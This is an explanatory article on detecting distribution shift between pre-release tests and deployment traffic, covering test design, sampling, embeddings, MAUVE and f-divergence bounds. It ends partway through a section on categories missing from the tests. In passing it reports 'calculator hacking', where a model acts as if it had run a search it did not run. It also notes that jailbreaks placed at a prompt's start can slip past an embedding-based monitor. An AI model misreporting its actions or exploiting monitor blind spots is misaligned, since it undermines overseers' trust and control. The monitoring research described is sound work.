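# Detecting distribution shift between pre-release tests and deployment, and choosing the divergence measure

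## Why test results can stop describing a deployed model

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a developer used to test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Before release, the developer runs the model on a set of inputs and records how often it fails. A chatbot might fail by giving a wrong answer or by complying with a request it should refuse. After release, the inputs come from users, who may write in other languages or at much greater length than the people who wrote the test. Shift detection is the statistical comparison of the two sets of data. Developers usually use it to find out when the old results may no longer apply and the tests need to be run again.

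A test result is an average. Give each response a loss, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the average loss is the failure rate. Write P for the reference distribution, the pattern of the pre-release data, and Q for the deployment distribution, the pattern of the data in some period after release. The test estimates

R_P = E_P[loss],

where E_P means the average over cases that follow P. The quantity that matters after release is R_Q = E_Q[loss], the same loss averaged over Q. If P and Q are the same, a score on data held back from training is an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment, as Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, point out. If they differ, the guarantee is gone.

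Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of short questions and 10% of questions about a pasted document. In a test with nine short questions for every document question, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. If half of all prompts after release contain a document, the failure rate rises to 6%. The increase comes entirely from the change in the mix of questions, since the chatbot handles each kind as well as before.

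This problem predates chatbots. Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting-recognition contest at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which Census workers wrote the training data and high-school students wrote the official test data. Systems with less than 1% error on the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. A change in the data does not always lower scores, though. When Thomas and colleagues grouped the scores of two current OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, by the year of the test material, both models did worse on newer material at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about the news.

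NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A shift among users doesn't affect benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed. R_P is an average over that wider universe, and it is a useful guide to R_Q only while users' questions resemble that universe. A test suite may also have been unrepresentative from the start.

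### Kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y its correct output. The probability of the pair factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) is how often x occurs and P(y | x) is how likely y is to be the correct output for x.

In an input shift, also called covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) and the model's behaviour on each input stay the same. For example, a developer tests a chatbot on office correspondence, but users start sending it school homework. Such shifts are easy to find in real traffic. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) assembled 192 cases across time, user groups and regions.

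Label shift is a change in how common each correct output is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs that go with each output, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a chatbot has to refuse 1% of requests during testing and 5% after it opens to the public, but the dangerous requests are similar to those in testing.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the correct output for the same input changes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of the question "Which team does Messi play for?" A model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain, although the right answer has become Inter Miami.

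Output shift is a change in what the model produces, whether caused by the inputs, the system or both. For example, a provider updates its chatbot, and the new version refuses medical questions that the old one answered. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists the parts of a language-model service, other than its prompts, that can drift: the model, the retrieval system that fetches documents for it, its tools, user feedback, and its refusal policy.

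The terminology is not settled. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) use "concept drift" for any change in the data-generating distribution, and note that a change in P(x) is often called "virtual drift" and a change in P(y | x) "real drift".

### Which shifts are visible without labels

A label here is the correct output for a case, or a trustworthy verdict on the model's response. Logs of prompts and responses are enough to detect input shift and output shift. Label shift usually changes the input distribution too, because P(x) is the sum over y of P(y) P(x | y). For example, if more requests call for refusal, more prompts will resemble the ones that call for refusal.

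A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct answers y change but the input distribution does not, so Q(x) = P(x). Anything computed from inputs alone, such as prompt length or topic, has the same distribution before and after the shift, and every distance between the two distributions is zero. The distribution of outputs is also unchanged, because an unchanged model maps the same inputs to the same outputs. The loss does change, because it compares the output with y. Suppose 3% of prompts ask questions whose answers have changed, and the model used to get all of them right and now gets them all wrong. The failure rate rises by three percentage points, while every statistic computed without labels stays the same.

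In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million consumer loans from eleven years. Damaging the input features raised one standard drift score by as much as 1.84, where a common alarm level is 0.2. Changing only which outcomes were correct left all four monitors exactly unchanged in every time window. The algebra guarantees this second result, so the experiment confirms that the monitors work as defined but provides no independent evidence about how often such shifts occur.

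Real concept shifts may well come with a change in the inputs. For example, users who receive an outdated answer may complain, and the complaints are new inputs. Label-free detectors assume that the inputs and the correct outputs tend to change together, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains.

The same visible shift can also have different consequences depending on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. If recorded listening drops, either people are listening less and more of them will leave, or a faulty database join has filled some activity counts with zeros and customers are as likely to stay as before. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) by reweighting old labelled cases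 to match the new inputs, a method that assumes the customers themselves have changed. The estimate was off by 0.01 when they had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, assuming that nothing had happened gave a smaller error of 0.09.

### Comparing two samples

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. A developer cannot observe P or Q directly and has only a finite sample of recorded cases from each. A statistical distance measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the distance between them will generally be above zero even when there is no shift.

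A two-sample test deals with this by working out how large a distance chance alone would produce. One version needs no theory. Pool the two samples, shuffle them, deal them into two piles of the original sizes and compute the distance between the piles, then repeat a few thousand times. The share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value: the probability of a distance this large if both samples came from one distribution. (It is not the probability that there has been no shift, a common misreading.)

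Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference prompts contain a pasted document, and 130 of 1,000 prompts from last week do. The p-value for the difference is about 0.035. If the developer raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05, the false alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm when there is no shift, is about 5% for each test. Power is the probability of an alarm when there is a shift. If the true shares are 10% and 13%, power is only about 56% with 1,000 prompts in each sample and about 10% with 100. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed when the samples are small.

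Large samples create the opposite problem, because the test can flag shifts too small to act on. With 100,000 prompts each from testing and deployment, a change from 10.0% to 10.3% gives a p-value of about 0.026 and triggers an alert. At the failure rates in the earlier example, that shift adds 0.024 of a percentage point to the chatbot's failure rate, and few developers would repeat a safety evaluation for that.

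So whether there is any shift and whether it is large enough to matter are separate questions, and they need separate tests. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, set them up in this way for clinical models. One test has the null hypothesis that the data distributions before and after deployment are equal. The other has the null hypothesis that performance has dropped by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write the second condition in terms of risk. In the notation used here, a shift is harmful when

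R_Q > R_P + ε,

with ε the tolerance, and benign otherwise. For them a false alarm is a warning about a benign shift, and the rate they control is the probability that the monitor ever gives one, however long it runs. One of their illustrations is a label shift in which the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The two classes lie so far apart that a classifier that separated them before still does.

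Benign shifts seem to be common. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, write that distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of deployed supply-chain models in which every shift test gave a highly significant result, but none mattered operationally.

Only the first question can be answered without labels. Some distances give an upper bound on R_Q − R_P, but under assumptions that need checking. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) answers the second question with fewer true labels. Another model labels most of the new cases, and a small set of true labels is used to correct its bias. The method's limit on false alarms holds however poor the model's labels are, but every monitoring round still requires some true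 labels.

### From reference data to a decision

A complete monitoring procedure has five steps, and each inherits the mistakes of the one before.

1. **Reference data.** The developer chooses the sample that stands for P. It may be the test inputs themselves, or records from an earlier period in which the model performed acceptably.
2. **Representation.** Raw text has to become numbers or categories before anyone can compare distributions. In the example above each prompt became a yes or a no, according to whether it contained a document. A switch from English to Spanish would not register.
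3. **Distance.** A formula turns the two sets of represented data into one number. For the yes-or-no example, the difference between the two shares, 0.03, will do.
4. **Alarm.** A rule fixes how large the number must be before someone hears about it, and with that the false alarm rate and the power.
5. **Decision.** People decide what to do. They may label a fresh sample, repeat some or all of the pre-release tests, repair a broken data feed, or leave things alone. Xie adds recalibration, switching to a fallback and suspending a particular feature.

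Most research concerns the second, third and fourth steps. For example, Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of reducing images to a few numbers and then testing whether the two samples differ.

### What practitioners report

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the fullest recent account of how people who run AI systems see monitoring. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of the NIST AI Consortium. The listed attendances add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250. Nobody recorded the sessions. Two reviewers sorted near-verbatim notes by theme, together with excerpts from a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. The report catalogues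 difficulties that practitioners and researchers raised but does not estimate how common each one is.

Attendees raised several concerns that bear directly on shift. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a corrective action or a review. They also complained that they lacked good ground-truth data to measure performance against. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues, who describe labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Delay is inherent in lending and fraud detection, where Solozobov puts it at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

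The NIST report lists detecting performance degradation and drift as a barrier, but its passage on the subject contains only another quotation from Dolin and colleagues and two questions from attendees, one of them "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The paper by Dolin and colleagues covers predictive models in medicine and expressly excludes large language models, whereas the NIST report is mainly about generative systems. We can reasonably conclude that practitioners find drift hard to detect, but the report does not cover how hard it is to detect in a chatbot, or with which methods.

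The report by Rao and colleagues lists cadence, meaning how often to monitor and when to test again, among its open questions. Attendees asked what the right interval was, whether "continuous" monitoring really meant continuous, and whether the calendar or events should determine the timing. Rao and colleagues also quote a question from the literature, Berglund's "What criteria should trigger a re-evaluation?" A monitoring team has to answer this question before any distance measure is useful to it.

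## Choosing the reference data and the features to compare

### Test prompts or past traffic

If the reference distribution P is the set of test prompts, comparing it with live traffic shows whether the tests cover what people now use the model for. If P is a sample of the traffic at release, the comparison shows whether use has changed since then.

Test prompts differ from ordinary traffic by design, because safety teams choose hard, severe or adversarial prompts to see how the model behaves in situations that ordinary users rarely create. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this difference at OpenAI by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations.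 Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, and a value of 1 means they don't overlap. Between the test transcripts and the real ones, it is therefore at least about 0.94. A monitor that used such a test suite as P would raise an alarm every day from release onward.

A list of the gaps between test prompts and deployment traffic is more useful here than a single distance. Suppose half the test prompts are attempts to extract dangerous instructions, compared with 0.1% of traffic. The distance is large but requires no action. If 8% of traffic consists of requests for tax advice and the tests include none, that gap adds only 0.08 to the total variation distance, but it does require new tests.

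Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared real questions to chatbots with ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than in the user data. Users often asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which are almost absent from the benchmark. About 60% of benchmark questions asked for a fact, some 40 percentage points more than in the user data, where requests for advice or help with writing were more common. The difference in question type persisted within atmospheric science, so adding textbook-style policy questions to the benchmark would not remove it.

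A test suite can be good without imitating deployment traffic. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes one that mixes real, expert-written and synthetic prompts, because it also has to probe known weaknesses and include enough high-risk prompts for statistically meaningful findings. About 65% of the prompts are meant to stay the same between evaluation cycles so that scores remain comparable. A suite may also have gaps in the range of difficulty it covers. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution over how hard its questions are.

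Traffic from the time of release is the better reference for deciding when to repeat the tests, provided the tests covered that traffic. If they did not, the monitor can go a year without raising an alert while the model fails on requests that nobody tested.

A new model has no traffic before release, but its predecessor usually does. Williams and colleagues take conversations from the previous model's deployment, cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. The same conversations can serve as both the test set and P. How closely they resemble later use affects how accurate the predictions are. Predicted rates of undesired behaviour were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024.

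### Time windows and missing traffic

A developer can compare each week's traffic with the traffic at release or with the week before. Suppose the share of prompts with a pasted document rises by half a percentage point a week, from 10% to 23% over six months, and the developer samples 1,000 prompts a week. Each week-on-week test at the 5% level has only about a 7% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. A test of the final week against release is almost certain to raise one. Comparing with the previous week works well for catching sudden breaks, such as a faulty update, but is a poor way to decide whether old test results still hold.

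The length of the window matters too. Suppose traffic is equal each day, and homework makes up 20% of prompts on weekdays and 5% at weekends, or 15.7% over the full week. With enough data, a monitor that compares single days with a full-week reference will raise an alarm every day, even though users' habits have not changed. Comparing whole weeks, or Saturdays with Saturdays, avoids this. But a long window dilutes brief events. A one-day surge of ten percentage points adds only 1.4 points to the weekly share.

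Williams and colleagues chose a long stretch of traffic as the reference period, for breadth and to even out seasonal patterns. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. Rates of undesired behaviour typically varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. The researchers caution that updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) confound this comparison.

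Logs also omit some traffic. The ChatGPT data in that study come only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and every conversation with an attached file. In the example of the chatbot whose failure rate rises from 2.8% to 6% because more prompts come with documents, users might attach the documents as files instead of pasting them. A log with these exclusions would then contain only the short questions, whose failure rate stays at 2%.

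If a fixed share w of the traffic is missing from the log, a shift confined to that share leaves every measured distance at zero, even though the total variation distance across all traffic can be as large as w. A filter can also create an apparent shift. When a large company moves its staff from consumer to enterprise accounts, their prompts disappear from the log, and the monitor registers a change although the same people are asking the same things. P and Q therefore need the same filters, and a developer who changes the filters needs a new reference sample.

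### What to compare

The simplest representation is a set of raw features, such as length, language, time of day and whether the prompt contains a document. These features take little compute and are easy to interpret, but they can give different results from richer representations of the same data. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated customer-service conversations with real ones. The simulated conversations had many more words and turns, but their average embedding was closer to that of the real conversations than the average embedding of an off-topic control group was. A monitor that compares average embeddings might well miss simulated data that a monitor of length would flag.

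Topic categories are easier to act on, because testers who see a rise in medical questions have some idea which tests to run. Liu and colleagues had a language model give each text up to three ranked topics from a list of 25, weighted 3:2:1 when there were three. They kept only the texts that fitted the list. That was reasonable for their comparison, but a monitor that did the same would discard texts on new topics, which the tests are least likely to cover. Adding an "other" category, with an alarm that goes off when it gets too large, would partly fix this.

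An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings let us compare texts without naming the topics in advance. However, a change in an embedding doesn't show what changed in the texts, and the network's training determines which differences between texts count as large.

Another option is to compare the output probabilities of a classifier. For instance, a moderation model may give each prompt a probability of being about violence, self-harm or fraud. A shift in those probabilities is likely to matter for safety, but prompts may also change in ways that don't affect them.

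Finally, a grader model can label behaviour in the responses. Williams and colleagues used graders for 20 categories of undesired behaviour and froze each grader's instructions before release, so that changes to the instructions could not affect the measured rate. These labels are closest to what a developer cares about, but the behaviours can be very rare. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. A sample of 1,000 responses would have about a 70% chance of containing no cases.

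### Processing cannot add information

A representation can merge prompts that differ, and no f-divergence can recover the difference afterwards. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(P, Q) = Σ_x Q(x) f(P(x) / Q(x)),

where f is a convex function (one that curves upwards) with f(1) = 0. Assume for simplicity that Q(x) > 0 for every prompt x. Let T be the representation, and let P_T(z) and Q_T(z) be the probabilities that T(x) = z under P and Q. Then, with both sums running over the prompts x for which T(x) = z,

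P_T(z) / Q_T(z) = Σ [Q(x) / Q_T(z)] · [P(x) / Q(x)],

Q_T(z) f(P_T(z) / Q_T(z)) ≤ Σ Q(x) f(P(x) / Q(x)).

The first line expresses the new ratio as a weighted average of the old ones. The second line follows because a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function (Jensen's inequality). Summing over z gives D_f(P_T, Q_T) ≤ D_f(P, Q), which is the data-processing inequality.

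Suppose that at release all prompts are in English and 10% contain a document. Later, half of the prompts are in Spanish, and 10% in each language contain a document. Call the distribution at release P and the later one Q. If the features are the prompt's language and whether it contains a document, the KL divergence from P to Q, which is the average under P of the natural logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), is log 2, or about 0.69. If the only feature is whether a prompt contains a document, the divergence is zero.

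*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) shows exactly how much KL divergence is lost when the representation is a set of clusters. The divergence between the full distributions equals the divergence between the cluster frequencies plus the average divergence within clusters. A monitor that counts only cluster membership misses the second term, which in the Spanish example is the whole 0.69.

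The inequality does not hold for every distance. Multiplying each feature by ten, for example, multiplies the Wasserstein distance by ten. But if the features have the same distribution under P and Q, any distance between those two distributions is zero.

The inequality applies to the true distributions, but a developer has only samples. With samples, discarding irrelevant detail can make a real shift easier to detect, so the richest representation is not necessarily the best one in practice.

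### Detection rates in "Failing Loudly"

Rabanser and colleagues' 2018 experiments show this on images. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating and zooming, removing examples of one class, or altering images to fool a classifier. The changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. They combined several representations with several two-sample tests, drew between 10 and 10,000 shifted images, and set the false alarm rate at 5%. The table gives the share of shifts detected by each of a selection of these combinations. "Separately" means a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature, and "jointly" means a single test with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which they ran on at most 1,000 images.

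| Representation | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, jointly | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| 32 numbers from an untrained network, jointly | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier's probabilities, separately | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's top class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell P from Q | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

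Tests on the classifier's probabilities detected more shifts than tests on the raw pixels at every sample size, even though the pixels contain all the information in the probabilities. Part of the reason is the correction for multiple tests. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the false alarm rate for each pixel's test can be at most 0.05/784, or about 0.00006. With ten class probabilities, the limit is 0.005 per test. Keeping only the most likely class discards more information, and detection at 10,000 images falls from 79% to 57%, although some of that drop may come from using a different test.

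Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. With the classifier's probabilities and 10,000 images, the detection rate was 10% for slight noise, 70% for missing examples of one class and 100% for strong noise. A different mix of simulated shifts would have produced different averages, so the ranking of methods is more informative than the percentages, though it too comes from small images.

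Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is trivial to construct a shift that their representations miss entirely, but they speculate that such shifts are very unlikely when nobody is trying to evade detection. That assumption is reasonable for photographs of everyday objects but less safe for a chatbot, because some users work hard to make harmful requests look harmless.

### How MAUVE works, and a shift it passes over

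MAUVE is a common way of comparing two collections of text, and Seegmiller and Preum used it on user prompts. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed it to measure how close machine-written text is to human writing. A language model, by default GPT-2 Large, turns each text into an embedding. The k-means algorithm then pools the embeddings from both samples and sorts them into 500 clusters by nearest cluster centre. Counting each sample's texts in every cluster gives two histograms, which stand in for P and Q.

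The KL divergence between the histograms would be infinite if one sample had texts in a cluster where the other had none. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each histogram with mixtures of the two, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points

(exp(−c·KL(Q, R_λ)), exp(−c·KL(P, R_λ)))

trace a curve, where c is a scaling constant that Pillutla and colleagues set to 5. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve. It equals 1 when the histograms are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, so a low score means a large shift.

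Suppose prompts fall into two clusters, those with a document and those without, and their shares change from 10% and 90% to 50% each. At λ = 1/2, the mixture is 30% and 70%, the two KL divergences are 0.087 and 0.116, and the point on the curve is (0.65, 0.56). The area under the whole curve is about 0.67.

The embedding step can almost completely hide a shift. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took two sets of 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one set, they replaced the first ten tokens of every paragraph with random ones. With GPT-2 embeddings, the MAUVE score fell only from 0.961 to 0.949. With embeddings from RoBERTa, another language model, it fell from 0.969 to 0.037. When the random tokens were at the end of the paragraphs, the GPT-2 score fell to 0.005.

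MAUVE can miss changes near the start of a text, apparently because it uses GPT-2's internal state at the last token, and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby text. A monitor built this way could miss a new jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's refusals) that users paste at the top of otherwise ordinary prompts.

Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, reproduced this insensitivity. They also cite a proof that the last-token state almost always differs between different texts, so in principle the embedding still contains the information about the opening. Presumably, changing the opening moves most texts too little to put them in another cluster. Averaging the states of all tokens makes MAUVE more sensitive to openings but discards other information. For example, in one dimension, a text with token states −1 and 1 has the same average as a text with states 0 and 0. Inserting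 stray tokens at a rate of 10% was also enough to bring the averaged version's score close to zero, so it could not distinguish moderate corruption from severe.

Pillutla and colleagues reported that MAUVE ranked text generators almost identically whether it used GPT-2 or RoBERTa features (the rank correlation was 0.993), and that changing the number of clusters from 100 to 5,000 hardly affected the rankings. But a monitor with an alarm threshold depends on the score itself, which Kornhardt and colleagues found varied with the number of texts and clusters. With the usual one cluster for every ten texts, the score had not settled even at 5,000 texts. A threshold chosen with 5,000 prompts may therefore be wrong for 1,000. Seegmiller and Preum dealt with this by also computing their measures on 72 pairs of random samples, which showed what scores to expect without a systematic shift.

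The choice of clusters may also matter more than the choice of divergence. Pimentel and colleagues edited human-written texts in several ways and computed five divergences between cluster histograms. All five ranked the edits in the same order. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed any of the divergences, while removing all common function words changed them greatly.

### Comparing text embeddings

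Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, tested embeddings for drift monitoring. Several of them worked at Fiddler AI, which sells a monitoring platform that uses their method. Unlike MAUVE, the method finds clusters in the reference data alone and then keeps them fixed. It assigns each new text to the nearest cluster, then compares the reference and new histograms of cluster counts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric f-divergence. Fixed clusters make scores comparable from day to day, but texts on a new topic have to be assigned to old clusters.

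The researchers compared six text representations on newsgroup posts, online comments and Amazon food reviews. They simulated drift in the posts and comments by changing the mix of categories, and compared reviews from 2006 and 2007 with reviews from later years. Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, consistently detected drift poorly. BERT, an early language model, and TF–IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, did well in some cases and badly in others. The Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models did well throughout, though none of the three was always best.

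Sensitivity stopped improving at 6 to 10 clusters and at about 256 embedding dimensions. So few clusters were probably enough because the shifts in the experiment were broad, such as a change in the share of posts about science. If a type of prompt within one of ten large clusters grows from 0.1% to 1% of all traffic, that cluster's share rises by less than one percentage point. More clusters would isolate the change better, but each needs enough texts for a reliable count.

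More recent work suggests that the kind of representation matters more than the choice of sentence encoder. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how much human and language-model writing changes over time. Human writing changed more in roughly 68–80% of matched pairs when measured by sentence embeddings or by emotional and cognitive content, but in only 22–26% when measured by TF–IDF, which reverses the conclusion. Using a larger sentence encoder of a different design did not change the direction of the result. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) measures how much models' answers change when a prompt is reworded. The three sentence encoders it used also ranked the models consistently, though all three belong to one family. Neither study measured drift in user prompts, so a developer would still have to check an encoder on examples of the shifts that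 matter.

Gupta and colleagues also describe a live deployment on the search bar of an online design platform. The monitor compared a reference set of 500,000 queries with 1.3 million later ones, taken in 24-hour windows of roughly 17,000 queries each. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the increase came from one cluster, which contained gibberish and non-English queries. The cause was a change in how the company's data pipeline handled such queries.

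## f-divergences: measures built from probability ratios

Once a developer has sorted prompts into categories, it is natural to compare each category's share in deployment with its share in the tests. If prompts with a pasted document go from 10% to 50% of traffic, the ratio of the new share to the old is 5 for those prompts and about 0.56 for the rest. An f-divergence combines such ratios into one number. With p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities of outcome x under P and Q, and with deployment now in the numerator, the earlier formula becomes

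D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(q/p)] = Σ p(x) f(q(x)/p(x)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, credits Ali and Silvey, Csiszár, and Morimoto with introducing the family independently in the early 1960s.

The average of q/p under P is always 1, because Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1, so by Jensen's inequality the divergence is at least f(1) = 0. The choice of f determines how heavily ratios above and below 1 count. For example, with f(t) = t ln t, each term is p · (q/p) ln(q/p) = q ln(q/p), and the sum is the KL divergence from Q to P. The table lists the common choices of f and the value each gives for the shift from 10% to 50%.

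| Measure | f(t) | Sum over outcomes | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | ½ abs(t − 1) | ½ Σ abs(q − p) | 0 to 1 | 0.40 |
| KL(Q‖P) | t ln t | Σ q ln(q/p) | 0 to ∞ | 0.51 |
| KL(P‖Q) | −ln t | Σ p ln(p/q) | 0 to ∞ | 0.37 |
| Chi-square, χ²(Q‖P) | (t − 1)² | Σ (q − p)²/p | 0 to ∞ | 1.78 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | 1 − Σ √(pq) | 0 to 1 | 0.11 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[t ln t − (t + 1) ln((t + 1)/2)] | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) | 0 to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.10 |
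| PSI | (t − 1) ln t | Σ (q − p) ln(q/p) | 0 to ∞ | 0.88 |

M is the equal mixture of P and Q. Conventions vary. Sason omits the ½ from total variation, so his version ranges from 0 to 2. Jensen–Shannon has a maximum of 1 when the logarithms are base 2.

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* that PSI equals the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the two KL divergences. This follows from (q − p) ln(q/p) = q ln(q/p) + p ln(p/q). In the example, the KL divergences are 0.51 and 0.37, so PSI is 0.88.

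The Rényi divergences have an adjustable order α, which sets how much the largest ratios count:

D_α(Q‖P) = ln(Σ q^α p^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

Sason shows that each Rényi divergence is a one-to-one function of an f-divergence, although Rényi divergences are not f-divergences themselves. The limit at order 1 is KL(Q‖P), and order 2 gives ln(1 + χ²). *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) gives the limit as the order α goes to infinity, which is the logarithm of the largest value of q/p. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) shows that the divergence never decreases as the order rises. In the example, it is 0.22 at order ½, 0.51 at order 1, 1.02 at order 2 and ln 5 ≈ 1.61 at infinite order.

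### Limits on the change in failure rate

Some of these measures limit how much the failure rate can rise. Suppose the shift is a pure input shift, so that the failure rate on each kind of input, ℓ(x), stays the same. The overall rate then changes by

R_Q − R_P = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) ℓ(x).

Since ℓ(x) lies between 0 and 1, the change in average loss cannot exceed the total variation distance. For the chatbot whose failure rate rises from 2.8% to 6%, that limit is 40 percentage points, while the actual increase is 3.2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives another limit, the square root of χ²(Q‖P) times the standard deviation of the loss in the tests, which is 1.33 × 0.165, or 22 points. The largest ratio gives a third limit. No kind of input is more than five times as common in deployment as in the tests, so the failure rate is at most 5 × 2.8% = 14%.

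The three limits differ greatly when failures are rare. Suppose the tests had found one failure in 100,000 responses. After the same shift, the limit on the failure rate would still be about 40% using total variation, but about 0.4% using chi-square and 0.005% using the largest ratio. A small total variation distance therefore does little to rule out an increase in rare but serious failures.

All three limits hold only if the categories capture whatever makes the chatbot fail. If it fails mostly on very long documents, and those have become twenty times as common, a ratio of 5 for documents in general is too low.

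### Direction

KL(Q‖P) averages the log ratio over what users now send, and KL(P‖Q) averages it over what the developer tested. Suppose one topic grows from 0.1% to 10% of prompts while all the others shrink in proportion. KL(Q‖P) is 0.37 and χ²(Q‖P) is 9.8, but KL(P‖Q) is only 0.10. If the topic instead falls from 10% to 0.1%, the two KL values swap and χ²(Q‖P) is 0.11.

When the topic grows, the developer needs new tests, because the old ones hardly covered what is now a tenth of the traffic. If the topic shrinks instead, the old results for the other topics still hold, and only the weights in the average need to change. KL(Q‖P) and χ²(Q‖P) are therefore the better guides to when new tests are needed. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, also recommends putting the deployment distribution first, partly because the result measures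 how surprising the new data would be if nothing had changed.

A symmetric measure has the same value in both cases (0.47 for PSI and 0.10 for total variation), so it doesn't show the direction of the shift. A developer who prefers PSI can find the direction by listing each category's old and new shares. None of PSI's terms can be negative, so it is easy to see which categories contribute most.

Identifying which categories have changed takes more data than detecting that a change occurred. Ba simulated a shift concentrated on two of five categories, with a KL divergence of 0.05. With 500 cases in each sample, a rule based on each category's contribution to a test statistic identified exactly the right two 61% of the time. That rose to 83% with 1,000 cases and 98% with 5,000. In a separate simulation of a more even shift of the same size, a test for any change detected the shift 99.9% of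 the time with 1,000 cases.

### Categories missing from the tests

Sooner or later users will ask for something that no test prompt resembles. For such a category p is zero and the ratio q/p is infinite. Sason's general definition covers this case by splitting the divergence into three parts:

D_f(Q‖P) = [sum over outcomes that both have] + f(0) · P(vanished) + f*(0) · Q(new).

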